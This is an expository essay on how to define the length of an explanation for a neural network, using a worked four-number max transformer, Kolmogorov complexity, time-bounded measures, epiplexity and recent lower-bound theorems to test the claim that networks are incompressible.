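# Formal definitions of explanation length for neural networks

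## The claim that a network has no short explanation, and what it leaves unspecified

The explanation length of a neural network is the size, under some stated measure, of a description that accounts for what the network does. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay fixed. Together with the architecture, which specifies the multiplications and additions that use them, they determine one function from inputs to outputs. The people who train a network usually don't know how it arrives at its outputs.

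Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a network's parts produce its behavior. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe one of its main approaches as reverse engineering, which means breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. They say we understand a network when we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. This definition doesn't mention length, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether mechanistic explanations are unique, lists among the field's key assumptions that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behavior.

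The incompressibility claim is that a network's behavior has no faithful explanation much shorter than the network itself or the list of its behavior.

### The case for the claim

An early version of this claim came from neuroscience in 2019. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about many kinds of object in many kinds of scene. The code is much easier to understand than the weights. The argument was that brains may be similar, because the rules by which they develop and learn could be far simpler than the tuning and wiring that result. This version still allows a short description, consisting of the training program and its data.

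In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to the weather and the brain, complex systems in which countless weak interactions add up to behavior that no single part accounts for. They argue that interpretability researchers want a description of a huge model that is highly detailed but short enough for a person to hold in mind. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behavior to "less than a kilobyte or around a paragraph". If someone could, that might suggest that the model was needlessly large to begin with. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if there were simple rules for recognizing pedestrians in images, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". They grant that one can compress a model a good deal by picking out its core features,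 but only by losing the edge cases, the long tail of inputs where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise.

A terabyte model could have an explanation a thousand times shorter than its weights, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would still be right that no person could take it in, because it would be a gigabyte long. Even a kilobyte explanation would be a million times shorter than that. The claim that an explanation is too long for a human is therefore different from the claim that it is not much shorter than the network, and most of the essay's evidence concerns human limits. Hinton's remark is also about human limits, since programmers' failure to find simple rules for pedestrians is little evidence about whether a gigabyte of rules would work. The argument from needless size is better because it compares the explanation with the model rather than with what a reader can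 understand. But it works only if anyone who has a short explanation can turn it into a small model that also runs fast, and following a short description can take a very long time.

In online discussions, some alignment researchers put the claim more bluntly and expect a full explanation to be about as large as the network. A ten-terabyte model would then need a ten-terabyte manual, as long as roughly ten million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might cut that a hundredfold, to 100,000 copies. That is still far too long to read, but a hundredfold reduction would count as "much shorter" on most readings of the phrase, so allowing for it concedes much of the claim.

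*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a claim about the computation needed to predict a system's behavior, rather than the size of its explanation. It argues that an advanced agent acting in an environment will plausibly turn out to be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method predicts its behavior with less computation than running it in that same environment. Some systems with a one-line description are also computationally irreducible, so this claim can be true of a system that has a short explanation.

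### Replies

The replies below address the general position without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) considers the view that faithful explanations grow with the system until they are useless. He replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that we made, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This doesn't really answer the claim, because full access makes a network easier to study without making its explanation any shorter. A table of a billion random digits, for example, is also closed, deterministic and open to inspection, but it has no short description.

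A better reply is to produce short explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay defending the goal of fully understanding networks, cites progress on circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as producing one behavior. In 2022, the circuit for one simple language behavior included more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. Newer circuits for behaviors of roughly similar complexity need about half a dozen channels and neurons. The essay acknowledges that these newer circuits come from models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, so they show that some networks have short explanations but leave open whether ordinary networks do. A commenter on the essay restates the worry in a form that is harder to answer, writing that "reality is very detailed, AIs inherit a lot of that detail". The commenter adds that even a perfect answer to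 one narrow question needs an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it.

Very small networks give the skeptics some support. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, shared a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents them as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand a network fully. *AlgZoo* reports that the largest model the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, that model occupies 128 bytes, about two lines of print. Its weights are short enough to read, but reading them doesn't explain the model, so a short description is not necessarily an explanation. The failure to find an explanation for the larger models is weak evidence that none exists.

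Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the opposite conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that humans can understand everything important (in the weak form, most of what is important) for the behavior of an intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, and they leave it to others to define the class. They do expect some compression, because a network that does well on inputs outside its training data has exploited regularities in the data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. They also warn that a shorter description is not always easier to understand, giving the example of a zip file.

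The optimists and the skeptics each have a conjecture that still needs definitions. A network small enough to measure completely shows how much depends on those definitions.

### A network that outputs the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It has one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much each input contributes to the output. The 151 networks they trained from different random seeds gave the right answer on 99.92% of inputs on average. They found that the attention head in these networks weights larger numbers more heavily, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to into the output.

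The most literal description of such a network is a lookup table, which lists the output for every input. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, and each output takes 6 bits, so the table takes 100,663,296 bits.

The weights are much shorter. The network stores 32 numbers for each of the four positions and 32 for each of the 64 possible inputs, then four attention matrices of 32 by 32, then an output matrix of 32 by 64:

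4×32 + 64×32 + 4×32² + 32×64 = 8,320 weights.

At 32 bits each, the weights take 266,240 bits, 378 times fewer than the table. If the incompressibility claim means that no description of the network's behavior is shorter than the table, the network itself is a counterexample. The interesting question is whether any explanation is shorter than the weights.

The phrase "output the largest" has 18 characters, or 144 bits at 8 bits per character, which is about 1,800 times shorter than the weights. But it incorrectly describes the network on the 0.08% of inputs where the network doesn't output the largest number. An exact explanation has to include these exceptions, of which an average network has about 13,400.

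Suppose the explanation lists every exception. Each one needs 24 bits for the four inputs and 6 for the network's wrong answer, so the list takes about 403,000 bits, well over the length of the weights. A code that doesn't record the order of the exceptions is shorter. It needs about 157,000 bits to specify which 13,400 of the 16,777,216 possible input combinations are exceptions (the base-2 logarithm of the number of sets of that size), and about 80,000 more for the wrong answers. The total, roughly 240,000 bits, is nine tenths of the length of the weights.

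| Description | Length in bits | Inputs it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100,663,296 | all |
| Rule plus exceptions, written out | about 403,000 | all |
| Weights, at 32 bits each | 266,240 | all |
| Rule plus exceptions, compact code | about 240,000 | all |
| Rule "output the largest" | 144 | 99.92% |

The figure of 240,000 is an upper bound because it assumes the errors have no pattern, and they may well have one. The analysis by Gross and colleagues points to two possible sources of error. The copying step is reliable only for numbers above about 7, so the network may fail on the few thousand inputs made up entirely of smaller numbers. It may also fail when the largest number is only one more than three equal others, because the largest then has a weight of 3.4 against three weights of 1 and gets barely more than half of the attention. A clause beginning "except when" might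 describe thousands of errors in a few dozen bits.

Individual networks can also differ a lot from the average. Accuracy across the 151 networks has a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, nearly twice the average error rate. A network that makes no errors needs no list, but one that scores 99.77% has about 38,600 exceptions, and the compact code then takes about 625,000 bits, more than twice as many as the weights take.

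These numbers illustrate Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases. A very short rule covers almost everything, but describing the remainder takes nearly as much length as describing the whole network. The analogy is limited because the exceptions here are mistakes that an engineer would happily delete, while Hendrycks and Hiscott hold that the handling of exceptions is much of what makes a large model good.

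### Four choices

The claim that a network has no short explanation is neither true nor false until someone specifies a target, a measure, a fidelity tolerance and the background knowledge that doesn't count toward the explanation's length. For example, this network has an explanation about 1,800 times shorter than itself if one wrong prediction in a thousand is acceptable, but if no errors are acceptable, the best description in the table is only a tenth shorter than the network.

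The target of an explanation is what it has to account for. The rule "output the largest" accounts for the network's answers but doesn't specify its weights, since the same rule fits all 151 networks and each has its own weights. It doesn't specify the internal computation either, since a program that compares the numbers pair by pair follows the same rule but computes the answer differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's, layer by layer. The account in terms of attending and copying is meant to describe the internal computation and is somewhat longer than the rule. The target can also be narrower, such as behavior on the inputs that occur in practice, or a single property. "Accuracy is above 99%" is a very short statement about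 the network, though a proof of it may be much longer.

A measure of explanation length specifies a unit and a language. In Python, the rule is max(x), which takes six characters, or 48 bits, because Python has a built-in function for finding the largest value. Building the rule from logic gates would require circuitry to compare 6-bit numbers three times, and its length would be counted in gates. Counting the steps needed to run or check an explanation gives yet another ordering. *The limited upside of interpretability* concerns this last kind of length.

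Fidelity tolerance is how far the explanation may depart from the target, on average or in the worst case. The rule is excellent on average but wrong in the worst case, because it fails on at least one input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim they call Dmitry's Koan, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose the metric that defines precision. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build the trade-off into their framework by separating the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity and treating interpretation as a constrained optimization problem. Seen this way, a network has a length-error curve, which gives the shortest length achievable at each level of error, rather than a single explanation length. By the calculation above, the shortest length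 for an average network is at most 144 bits at an error of 0.08% and at most about 240,000 bits at zero error.

Free background is whatever an explanation may use without adding to its length. The 266,240 bits of weights reproduce the network only for a reader who already has the architecture, which the table above does not count. If the training program is also free, and training is exactly repeatable, 8 bits are enough to pick out any one of the 151 networks by its random seed. If the original network is free, "do what it does" is a complete and exact explanation.

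### Trivially true, trivially false, testable

With the four choices fixed the claim is definite, but it may still be empty. It is trivially true if it follows from the definition for any complex object. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, provides a recent case. Seiller defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose edges carry operations, and asks when a program has an algorithm much smaller than itself. Fix a function f that grows more slowly than n, so that f(n)/n goes to zero. A program P has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

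size(A) ≤ f(size(P)).

Seiller then shows by a counting argument that the proportion of programs of size n with a short description tends to zero as n grows. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and fewer than 2^(f(n)+1) descriptions of at most f(n) bits. If each description yields one program, the share of programs that have such a description is below 2^(f(n)+1−n). For the weights of the four-number network and descriptions a tenth as long, the share is less than one in 2^239,000.

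The argument does not use any facts about training, so it would apply equally to weights chosen at random. Trained networks are a tiny and very unusual part of all possible weight settings, and Seiller accordingly draws the conclusion only for "generic parameter configurations".

The counting also needs a fixed procedure that turns the algorithm back into the program, a condition that Seiller states when linking the definition to program length. Without that procedure, a single step labeled "compute the output" could stand for any program. Every network would then have an algorithm of size one, and the incompressibility claim would be trivially false. A loose enough tolerance has the same effect because it allows useless short descriptions. For the four-number network, "the output is a number from 0 to 63" is always true but does not help predict which number.

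The claim is testable if a feasible measurement could go either way. A testable version for one of the 151 networks with average accuracy might target the network's answer on every possible input and measure length in bits of Python source code. The explanation could use the language and its standard library without counting them, but not the weights or the training program. It could be wrong on at most one input in 100,000, and it would count as much shorter if it stayed under 26,600 bits, a tenth of the length of the weights. The bare rule fails this test because it is wrong about 80 times too often, and the compact list of exceptions fails because it is about nine times too long. Whether something in between passes depends on how much pattern the network's errors have, which no definition settles in advance. A computer can check any proposed explanation against all 16,777,216 inputs. One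 success would refute the claim for that network. Repeated failure would support the claim without proving it, because a shorter explanation might still turn up.

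## Length as the shortest program

The test for the four-number network counted length in Python source code, and another language would have given other lengths. Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object, depends much less on the language. For a string of bits x, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition:

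K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Here U is a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer when given the right program, and |p| is the length of the program p. A program that prints x may be shorter if it can also read another string y, and the conditional complexity K(x|y) is the minimum length in that case. The information in y does not count toward it. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) defines the complexity K(g) of a function g as the length of the shortest program that outputs g(x) for every input x.

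The function a network computes is at most slightly more complex than the network's weights, because a program that contains the weights and the architecture computes it. The function can also be simpler than the weights, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The four-number network represents each input as 32 numbers, and reordering those 32 channels consistently throughout the weights doesn't change its answers, apart from rounding. There are 32! orderings, so about 118 bits of the weights make no difference to behavior.

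The lookup table, by contrast, has almost the same complexity as the function. A program for the function can print the table by running on every input, and a program that prints the table can compute the function by looking up the input.

### Invariance and counting

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every x. To prove it, take a program s that makes V imitate U, and put s in front of the shortest program for x on U. V then outputs x, so

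K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |s|.

Swapping the machines gives the other direction, and c is the length of the longer imitation program. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) emphasizes that c depends on the two machines but not on x.

In practice, s is an interpreter, a program that runs one language inside another. A four-kilobyte interpreter takes 32,768 bits. That is negligible next to a terabyte model, but it is more than the test's 26,600-bit limit for an explanation of the four-number network. The theorem therefore helps least with the small networks that researchers can check completely.

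Seiller's counting argument is a variant of a standard result about strings. Each program outputs at most one string, and there are few short programs, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. For c = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

The same counting works for functions. Rao shows that at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have a program of k bits or fewer. There are 2^100,663,296 functions that take four numbers from 0 to 63 and return one such number. The chance that one drawn at random has a program as short as the network's weights is below 2^−100,397,055. Yet every network with this architecture, whatever its weights, computes a function that has a program of that length plus the code for the architecture. The architecture rules out nearly all functions before training begins, and training then selects among the rest by a definite procedure.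 Since a trained network is not a random draw, we can't infer anything about its complexity from the counting argument.

### Why the shortest program makes a poor test

In these terms, the incompressibility claim for exact behavior is that K(f), where f is the function a network computes, is not much smaller than the length of the weights. One difficulty is that the invariance theorem permits absurd machines. Given a universal machine U, we can build a machine U′ that prints the four-number network's weights if a program begins with 1, and runs the rest of the program on U if it begins with 0. U′ is still universal, because it can run any program for U with a single 0 added in front, but the weights have complexity 1 on U′. The same construction works for any network.

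*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that only "natural" machines, those without extreme biases, should count, and that natural machines can imitate one another with short programs. "Natural" is vague, but in practice researchers can fix the language before they train the network, so that nobody can build the weights into it. The objection shows that the language must be stated as part of the background that isn't counted toward the length, but it doesn't otherwise weaken the definition.

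A harder problem to fix is that no program can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose one could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds N. Writing down N takes only about log₂ N bits, so for a large enough N this program is shorter than N bits. But it prints a string whose shortest program is longer than N bits, which is a contradiction.

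Upper bounds on K(x) can still be computed. The standard method, described in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), is to run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one that has produced x so far. The bound eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell in general when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may still output x. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) traces the problem to the description language, which allows every possible program. A weaker language avoids the problem, and practical codes for networks use one.

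For any consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can list, Chaitin's theorem gives a constant c such that the theory cannot prove "K(x) > c" for any x. The argument uses a program that lists the theory's proofs until it reaches a proof of "K(x) > c" for some x, and then prints x. The program needs to contain only the axioms and the number c, so it is shorter than c bits when c is large enough. If it found such a proof, it would print x despite being shorter than c bits, which contradicts K(x) > c. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* shows that an algorithm can compute a suitable constant from the theory, but that no algorithm can produce, for every such theory, a string whose complexity exceeds that constant.

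The constant that *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) constructs depends on the theory and the machine, and estimates of its size vary. Finzi and colleagues put it at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses 5,000 bits as an illustration for ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives 100,000 as a rough ceiling for most natural choices. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) recounts the philosopher Panu Raatikainen's objection that the constant depends so strongly on the machine that it reveals little about the theory. The exact figure hardly matters for large networks, because even 100,000 bits is only 12.5 kilobytes. With a constant of that size, nobody could prove from ZFC that a terabyte model has no 13-kilobyte program. If the constant is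 a few thousand bits, nobody could even prove that the model has no one-kilobyte program, the length that Hendrycks and Hiscott thought unlikely to be enough.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* gives the example of a million coin tosses. The resulting string almost certainly has complexity above 100,000. There is no proof of this, but we can be confident of it because the counting argument applies to coin tosses. For a trained network, we have neither a proof nor the counting argument. Finding a short program would refute the claim that the network is incompressible, but we can't show that no such program exists. Many good scientific hypotheses are in the same position, so I would not reject the claim for that reason alone.

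 The trouble is that a refutation is far too easy to produce.

### The training recipe

Consider a program that contains the training code and the random seed, takes the training data as input, trains the network and prints the weights. If training is exactly repeatable, then

K(weights | data) ≤ |code| + |seed| + a constant.

If the training data counts as free background, the incompressibility claim is trivially false. Suppose the training code takes 100 kilobytes. A terabyte model then has an exact description ten million times shorter than itself. Any other network trained with the same code gets the same bound, even if its data were gibberish, so the bound does not depend on what the network learned. To predict a single answer from this description, a reader has to repeat the whole training run, which recovers the original weights but does not explain how they work.

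For the four-number network, the training data add very little to the program's length, because a few lines of code can draw examples with a seeded generator and label each with its largest number. This exposes a loophole in the test proposed earlier, which counts a training program toward an explanation's length but still allows an explanation to include one. A Python script of at most 3,325 characters that repeated the training exactly would pass, and it would reproduce every one of the network's mistakes. Matching the original run's rounding to the last bit would be tedious, but the test allows it.

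AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is a much larger example. Finzi and colleagues point out that it used no human games, that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and that the learning algorithm is also short. The resulting network has tens of millions of parameters. Counting the data toward the program's length makes no difference here because there are no outside data to count.

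Including the exact training data in the recipe makes a large difference for language models, because no short program is known that produces their text. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) measured how many bits this takes for networks of 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens (the small units a model reads, such as characters, word pieces or pixels). They started with prequential coding, in which a sender and a receiver begin with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each batch of data using the current network's predictions, so that well-predicted data take few bits, and both sides then train on the batch. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The message was longer than the 3.2 billion bits that the weights take at 32 bits each, so a recipe that includes the exact data is not a short description of these networks.

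Most of those bits record incidental details of the particular text, which a network hardly needs. Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced, omits these details. A student network generates candidate batches from its own predictions, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A teacher network, trained on real data, selects one batch for the student to train on, and the message records only which one. Each selection takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which measures how far their predictions differ, so it takes almost none where the two agree.

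For language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, this code takes around 1 bit per parameter, compared with 32 for the stored weights. At equal loss (the average error of a model's predictions), larger models also compressed to fewer total bits than smaller ones. This is good evidence that parameter counts greatly overstate how much a network has learned. It is weaker evidence against the incompressibility claim, because an existing network that someone wants to explain would be the teacher, and the code reproduces only the student exactly and the teacher approximately. The short message is also a training recipe, and decoding it takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

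### Adding a cost for running time

A natural repair is to make slow programs count as longer. Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U(p) = x within t steps }.

Doubling the running time adds one bit to Kt. Kt is computable because printing x directly gives an upper bound, and only finitely many combinations of program and running time fall below it. According to Lan and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber used this measure in 1997 in an algorithm that searches for simple networks.

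Kt does not rule out the training recipe. Training a language model with 70 billion parameters can take about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the base-2 logarithm of 10²⁵ is 83. If each operation counts as one step, Kt adds 83 bits to the recipe's length, while the weights at 16 bits each take more than a trillion bits. Running the finished model on one token adds 37 bits, so retraining it from scratch adds only 46 more.

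Time-bounded complexity instead sets a strict limit on running time. Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(|x|) steps, for a function t chosen in advance. Whether this excludes the training recipe depends on t. By the usual estimate, running a network of N parameters takes 2N operations per token, and training it on D tokens takes 6ND, or 120N² at 20 tokens per parameter. A limit proportional to N therefore excludes the recipe for large networks, while a limit proportional to N² allows it if the constant is large enough.

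For a test of explanations, limiting the time per answer makes more sense. Suppose a program must start afresh on each input and may take at most 1,000 times as long as the network does. Training takes about three times as long per example as running the network, so this limit excludes any recipe that trains on more than 333 examples. Adding it to the test for the four-number network would close the loophole. A limit on the total time for all 16,777,216 inputs would be much weaker, since training on 5.6 million examples takes about as long as running the finished network once on every input.

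Even a strict time limit admits some descriptions that explain nothing. Finzi and colleagues note that the output of a cryptographic random number generator has low time-bounded complexity, because the generator and its seed form a short, fast program. Without the seed, no feasible computation can tell that output from noise. Before training, a network whose starting weights come from such a generator also has a short, fast description, but it gives no insight into the network's behavior. The time limit covers running a program but not finding it, which can take vastly longer. For the same reason, Kᵗ is computable but hard to use in practice. An exhaustive search could in principle show that no program under 26,600 bits works, which gets around Chaitin's theorem, but it would have to try about 2^26,600 programs.

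### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, which separates structure from noise for an observer with limited computing time. It applies to a random variable X, usually a whole dataset. The candidates are programs P that assign a probability to every possible value of X and can both evaluate those probabilities and draw samples within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimizes

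|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The second term is the expected number of bits needed to record the data using P's predictions. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and it measures the structure that the observer can extract. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the value of the second term at P*, and it measures what remains unpredictable.

This definition handles pseudorandom numbers better. X ranges over all possible seeds, so P can't contain the right one. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost maximal entropy and almost constant epiplexity.

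Epiplexity excludes the training recipe only when the time limit T is too short to run it, as the four-number network shows. Suppose the data are the network's answers to all inputs, and the inputs are given. If T is too short for training, the best program known is "output the largest" with a small allowance for error, which takes a few hundred bits and leaves about 240,000 bits of exceptions. Writing the exceptions into the program would only move those bits from one term to the other. If T is long enough for training, a recipe of, say, 20,000 bits would leave no exceptions and give a far smaller total, so the program part would grow from a few hundred bits to 20,000.

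Finzi and colleagues measured epiplexity on data from elementary cellular automata. In these automata, each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and updates by a fixed rule based on its own state and its two neighbors' states. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits specify any of them. The researchers trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Data from rule 15 had little epiplexity and little entropy, because the pattern is easy to learn. Rule 30 gave maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity, while rule 54 gave a lot of epiplexity and moderate entropy. Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes these processes, since their programs have nearly the same length.

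In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the state after 64 updates in one jump, and others worked through it in 16 stages. At low compute the direct models did better, and their epiplexity at first rose with compute, probably because they were learning more of the patterns that the rule produces. Above a certain amount of compute, the staged models did better and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because those models had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. A process can therefore have a short explanation that is slow to use, while all its fast explanations are long, so the incompressibility claim can be true at one time limit and false at another.

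Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the board followed by the moves. Swapping the two parts takes a very short program, so it hardly changes Kolmogorov complexity. Epiplexity was higher with the board first, and after further training those models were clearly better at judging who was ahead in a position, though no better at chess puzzles. In datasets of 5 billion tokens each, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random.

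All these figures are estimates, since nobody can search every program. Finzi and colleagues train networks of many sizes and measure the length of the training run with prequential or requential coding. The time for training and the time for evaluating the data both count against T. They therefore measure epiplexity with training recipes whose data add to the length. The prequential version subtracts the code length of the data under the final network, which leaves the area under the loss curve above its final level. This is a heuristic, and its result is usually several times larger than that of the requential code. Both methods take a lot of compute, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither provides a signal for each batch that is easy enough to compute to train a network on directly.

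For very large datasets, Finzi and colleagues extrapolate from published scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. With unlimited compute, their prequential estimate for a dataset of M tokens approaches

S = β/(1−β) × D₀^β × M^(1−β),

where β and D₀ are constants fitted to each kind of data. For text, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 billion. A trillion tokens then give about 90 billion bits after conversion from natural-log units, or roughly 11 gigabytes. That is about a hundredth of a terabyte model and about ten million times longer than the one-kilobyte explanation that Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted. If the extrapolation is roughly right, what a model learns from that much text is much shorter than a terabyte of weights and still far too long for anyone to read.

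No comparable lower bound exists. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, there are datasets whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their size. That logarithm is about 40 for a dataset of a trillion bits.

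## Theorems that faithful explanations must be long

Chaitin's theorem prevents anyone from proving that a particular large network has no short program. Three recent papers instead prove conditional results, in which an explanation must be at least as long as some quantity that nobody can compute. How far these results support the incompressibility claim depends on how large that quantity is for real networks and how exact the explanation must be.

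### An explanation simpler than the network is wrong somewhere

Rao treats a network as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f and that a person can interpret. A function is simpler if its Kolmogorov complexity K is lower. Rao's complexity gap theorem is that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where the constant c depends only on the universal machine, then g differs from f on at least one input.

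To prove this, suppose g gave the same output as f on every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) therefore could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. The argument uses only the definition of K and nothing about neural networks, and it works even without the constant.

The theorem guarantees only that a much simpler explanation is wrong on at least one input. The rule "output the largest" is wrong on thousands of inputs to an average four-number network, but we know that from testing the networks, not from the theorem.

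The theorem also compares the explanation's length with K(f), while the incompressibility claim compares it with the length of the weights or the lookup table. Rao concludes that no representation simpler than the model can explain it perfectly, which is true only if "the model" means the shortest program for f. If that program were a thousand times shorter than the weights, it would be an exact explanation of the network, and the theorem would still hold. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether the incompressibility claim is true for a given network.

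### How error falls with length

Two functions that Rao defines along the way are more useful than the theorem. The explanation error function gives the smallest error that any explanation of limited complexity can achieve:

ε_f(k) = inf { error(f, g) : K(g) ≤ k }.

Its dual, the explanation complexity function, gives the smallest complexity that achieves a given error:

κ_f(δ) = min { k : some g with K(g) ≤ k has error(f, g) ≤ δ }.

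Rao shows that ε_f(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ_f(δ), so both functions describe the same length-error curve. At zero error, κ_f(0) = K(f). The complexity gap theorem concerns only that point, and the interesting question is the shape of the rest of the curve.

If every wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and we judge explanations by their worst case, the error is 1 for every length below K(f) and 0 from K(f) on. The average error is more informative. For explanations of an average four-number network written in Python, it has already fallen to 0.08% at 48 bits, the length of max(x).

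Rao also proves that, beyond some length, each further bit reduces the error by no more than the bit before it, and interprets this as a law of diminishing returns. But the error is zero at every length from K(f) onward, so the statement is trivially true at those lengths, and it needn't hold at any shorter one. Suppose the four-number network's errors have no pattern except that a training recipe of 20,000 bits reproduces them all. A program slightly shorter than the recipe could correct perhaps a thousand of the 13,400 errors by listing them. At 20,000 bits, the program could use the recipe instead, which would eliminate the remaining 12,400 at once.

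For functions drawn at random, the error stays high even for long explanations. Rao considers yes-or-no functions of n bits, whose lookup tables have 2ⁿ entries. The calculation in the proof shows that for almost all of these functions, every explanation shorter than about 18% of the table's length errs on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims that this holds for explanations up to nearly the full length of the table, but a program that stores 60% of the table and answers "no" everywhere else errs on only about 20% of inputs. The 18% bound is still a strong result, though like other counting arguments it doesn't carry over to trained networks.

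### Smooth functions and the worst case

Rao's bounds for smooth functions look more relevant, since small changes to a network's input often change its output only a little. Take a function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1. It is L-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

so that moving the input a short distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. To explain such a function to within δ, cut the space of inputs into cubes and record the value of f at the center of each. With m cubes along each side, the error is at most L√d/(2m), so m = L√d/(2δ) is enough. The explanation then lists mᵈ values, and its length grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

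That length is always sufficient, but it may not be necessary. For a lower bound, Rao argues that every explanation of at most k bits has a worst-case error of at least a constant times L × 2^(−k/d). This can't be true of every L-Lipschitz function, because a function that always outputs zero is L-Lipschitz for any L, and a tiny program reproduces it exactly. In the proof, Rao divides the inputs into at most 2^(k+1) regions and then assumes that f varies across the largest region by as much as the Lipschitz condition allows, which is true only of the steepest functions in the class. Rao also says the bound confirms that exponential growth is unavoidable, but solving it for k gives only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows in proportion to d.

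A standard counting argument shows that the explanation length for the worst function grows exponentially with the number of inputs. We can divide the input space into N cubes of side 2δ/L and put either a peak or a dip in each, as steep as the Lipschitz condition allows. Two such functions that differ in any cube are 2δ apart at its center, so no explanation can have an error below δ for both. There are 2ᴺ of these functions, each needing its own explanation, so at least one needs N bits or more. For ten inputs, L = 1 and an error below 0.1, N is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. Other functions in the same class have short explanations, such as the average of the ten inputs, which can be computed in one line of code.

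With 100 inputs, the same calculation gives 5¹⁰⁰ bits, roughly 10⁷⁰. Any real network has a far shorter exact explanation, because its weights are one and they fit on a disk. So the fact that a network belongs to a class containing some functions that need explanations this long is almost no evidence that the network itself is hard to explain.

### A lower bound from the difficulty of the task

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, derive a bound on explanation length from the task an AI system performs. They describe the system by Q(y|x), the probability that it gives answer y to question x. A string e is a completely faithful explanation if a fixed interpretation program can compute these probabilities from e to any desired precision. Without that requirement, someone could number all AI systems and use each one's number as its explanation.

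The weights and source code together are completely faithful in this sense. A training recipe is too, because the definition doesn't limit running time. Suzuki and Wang leave adding such a limit to future work.

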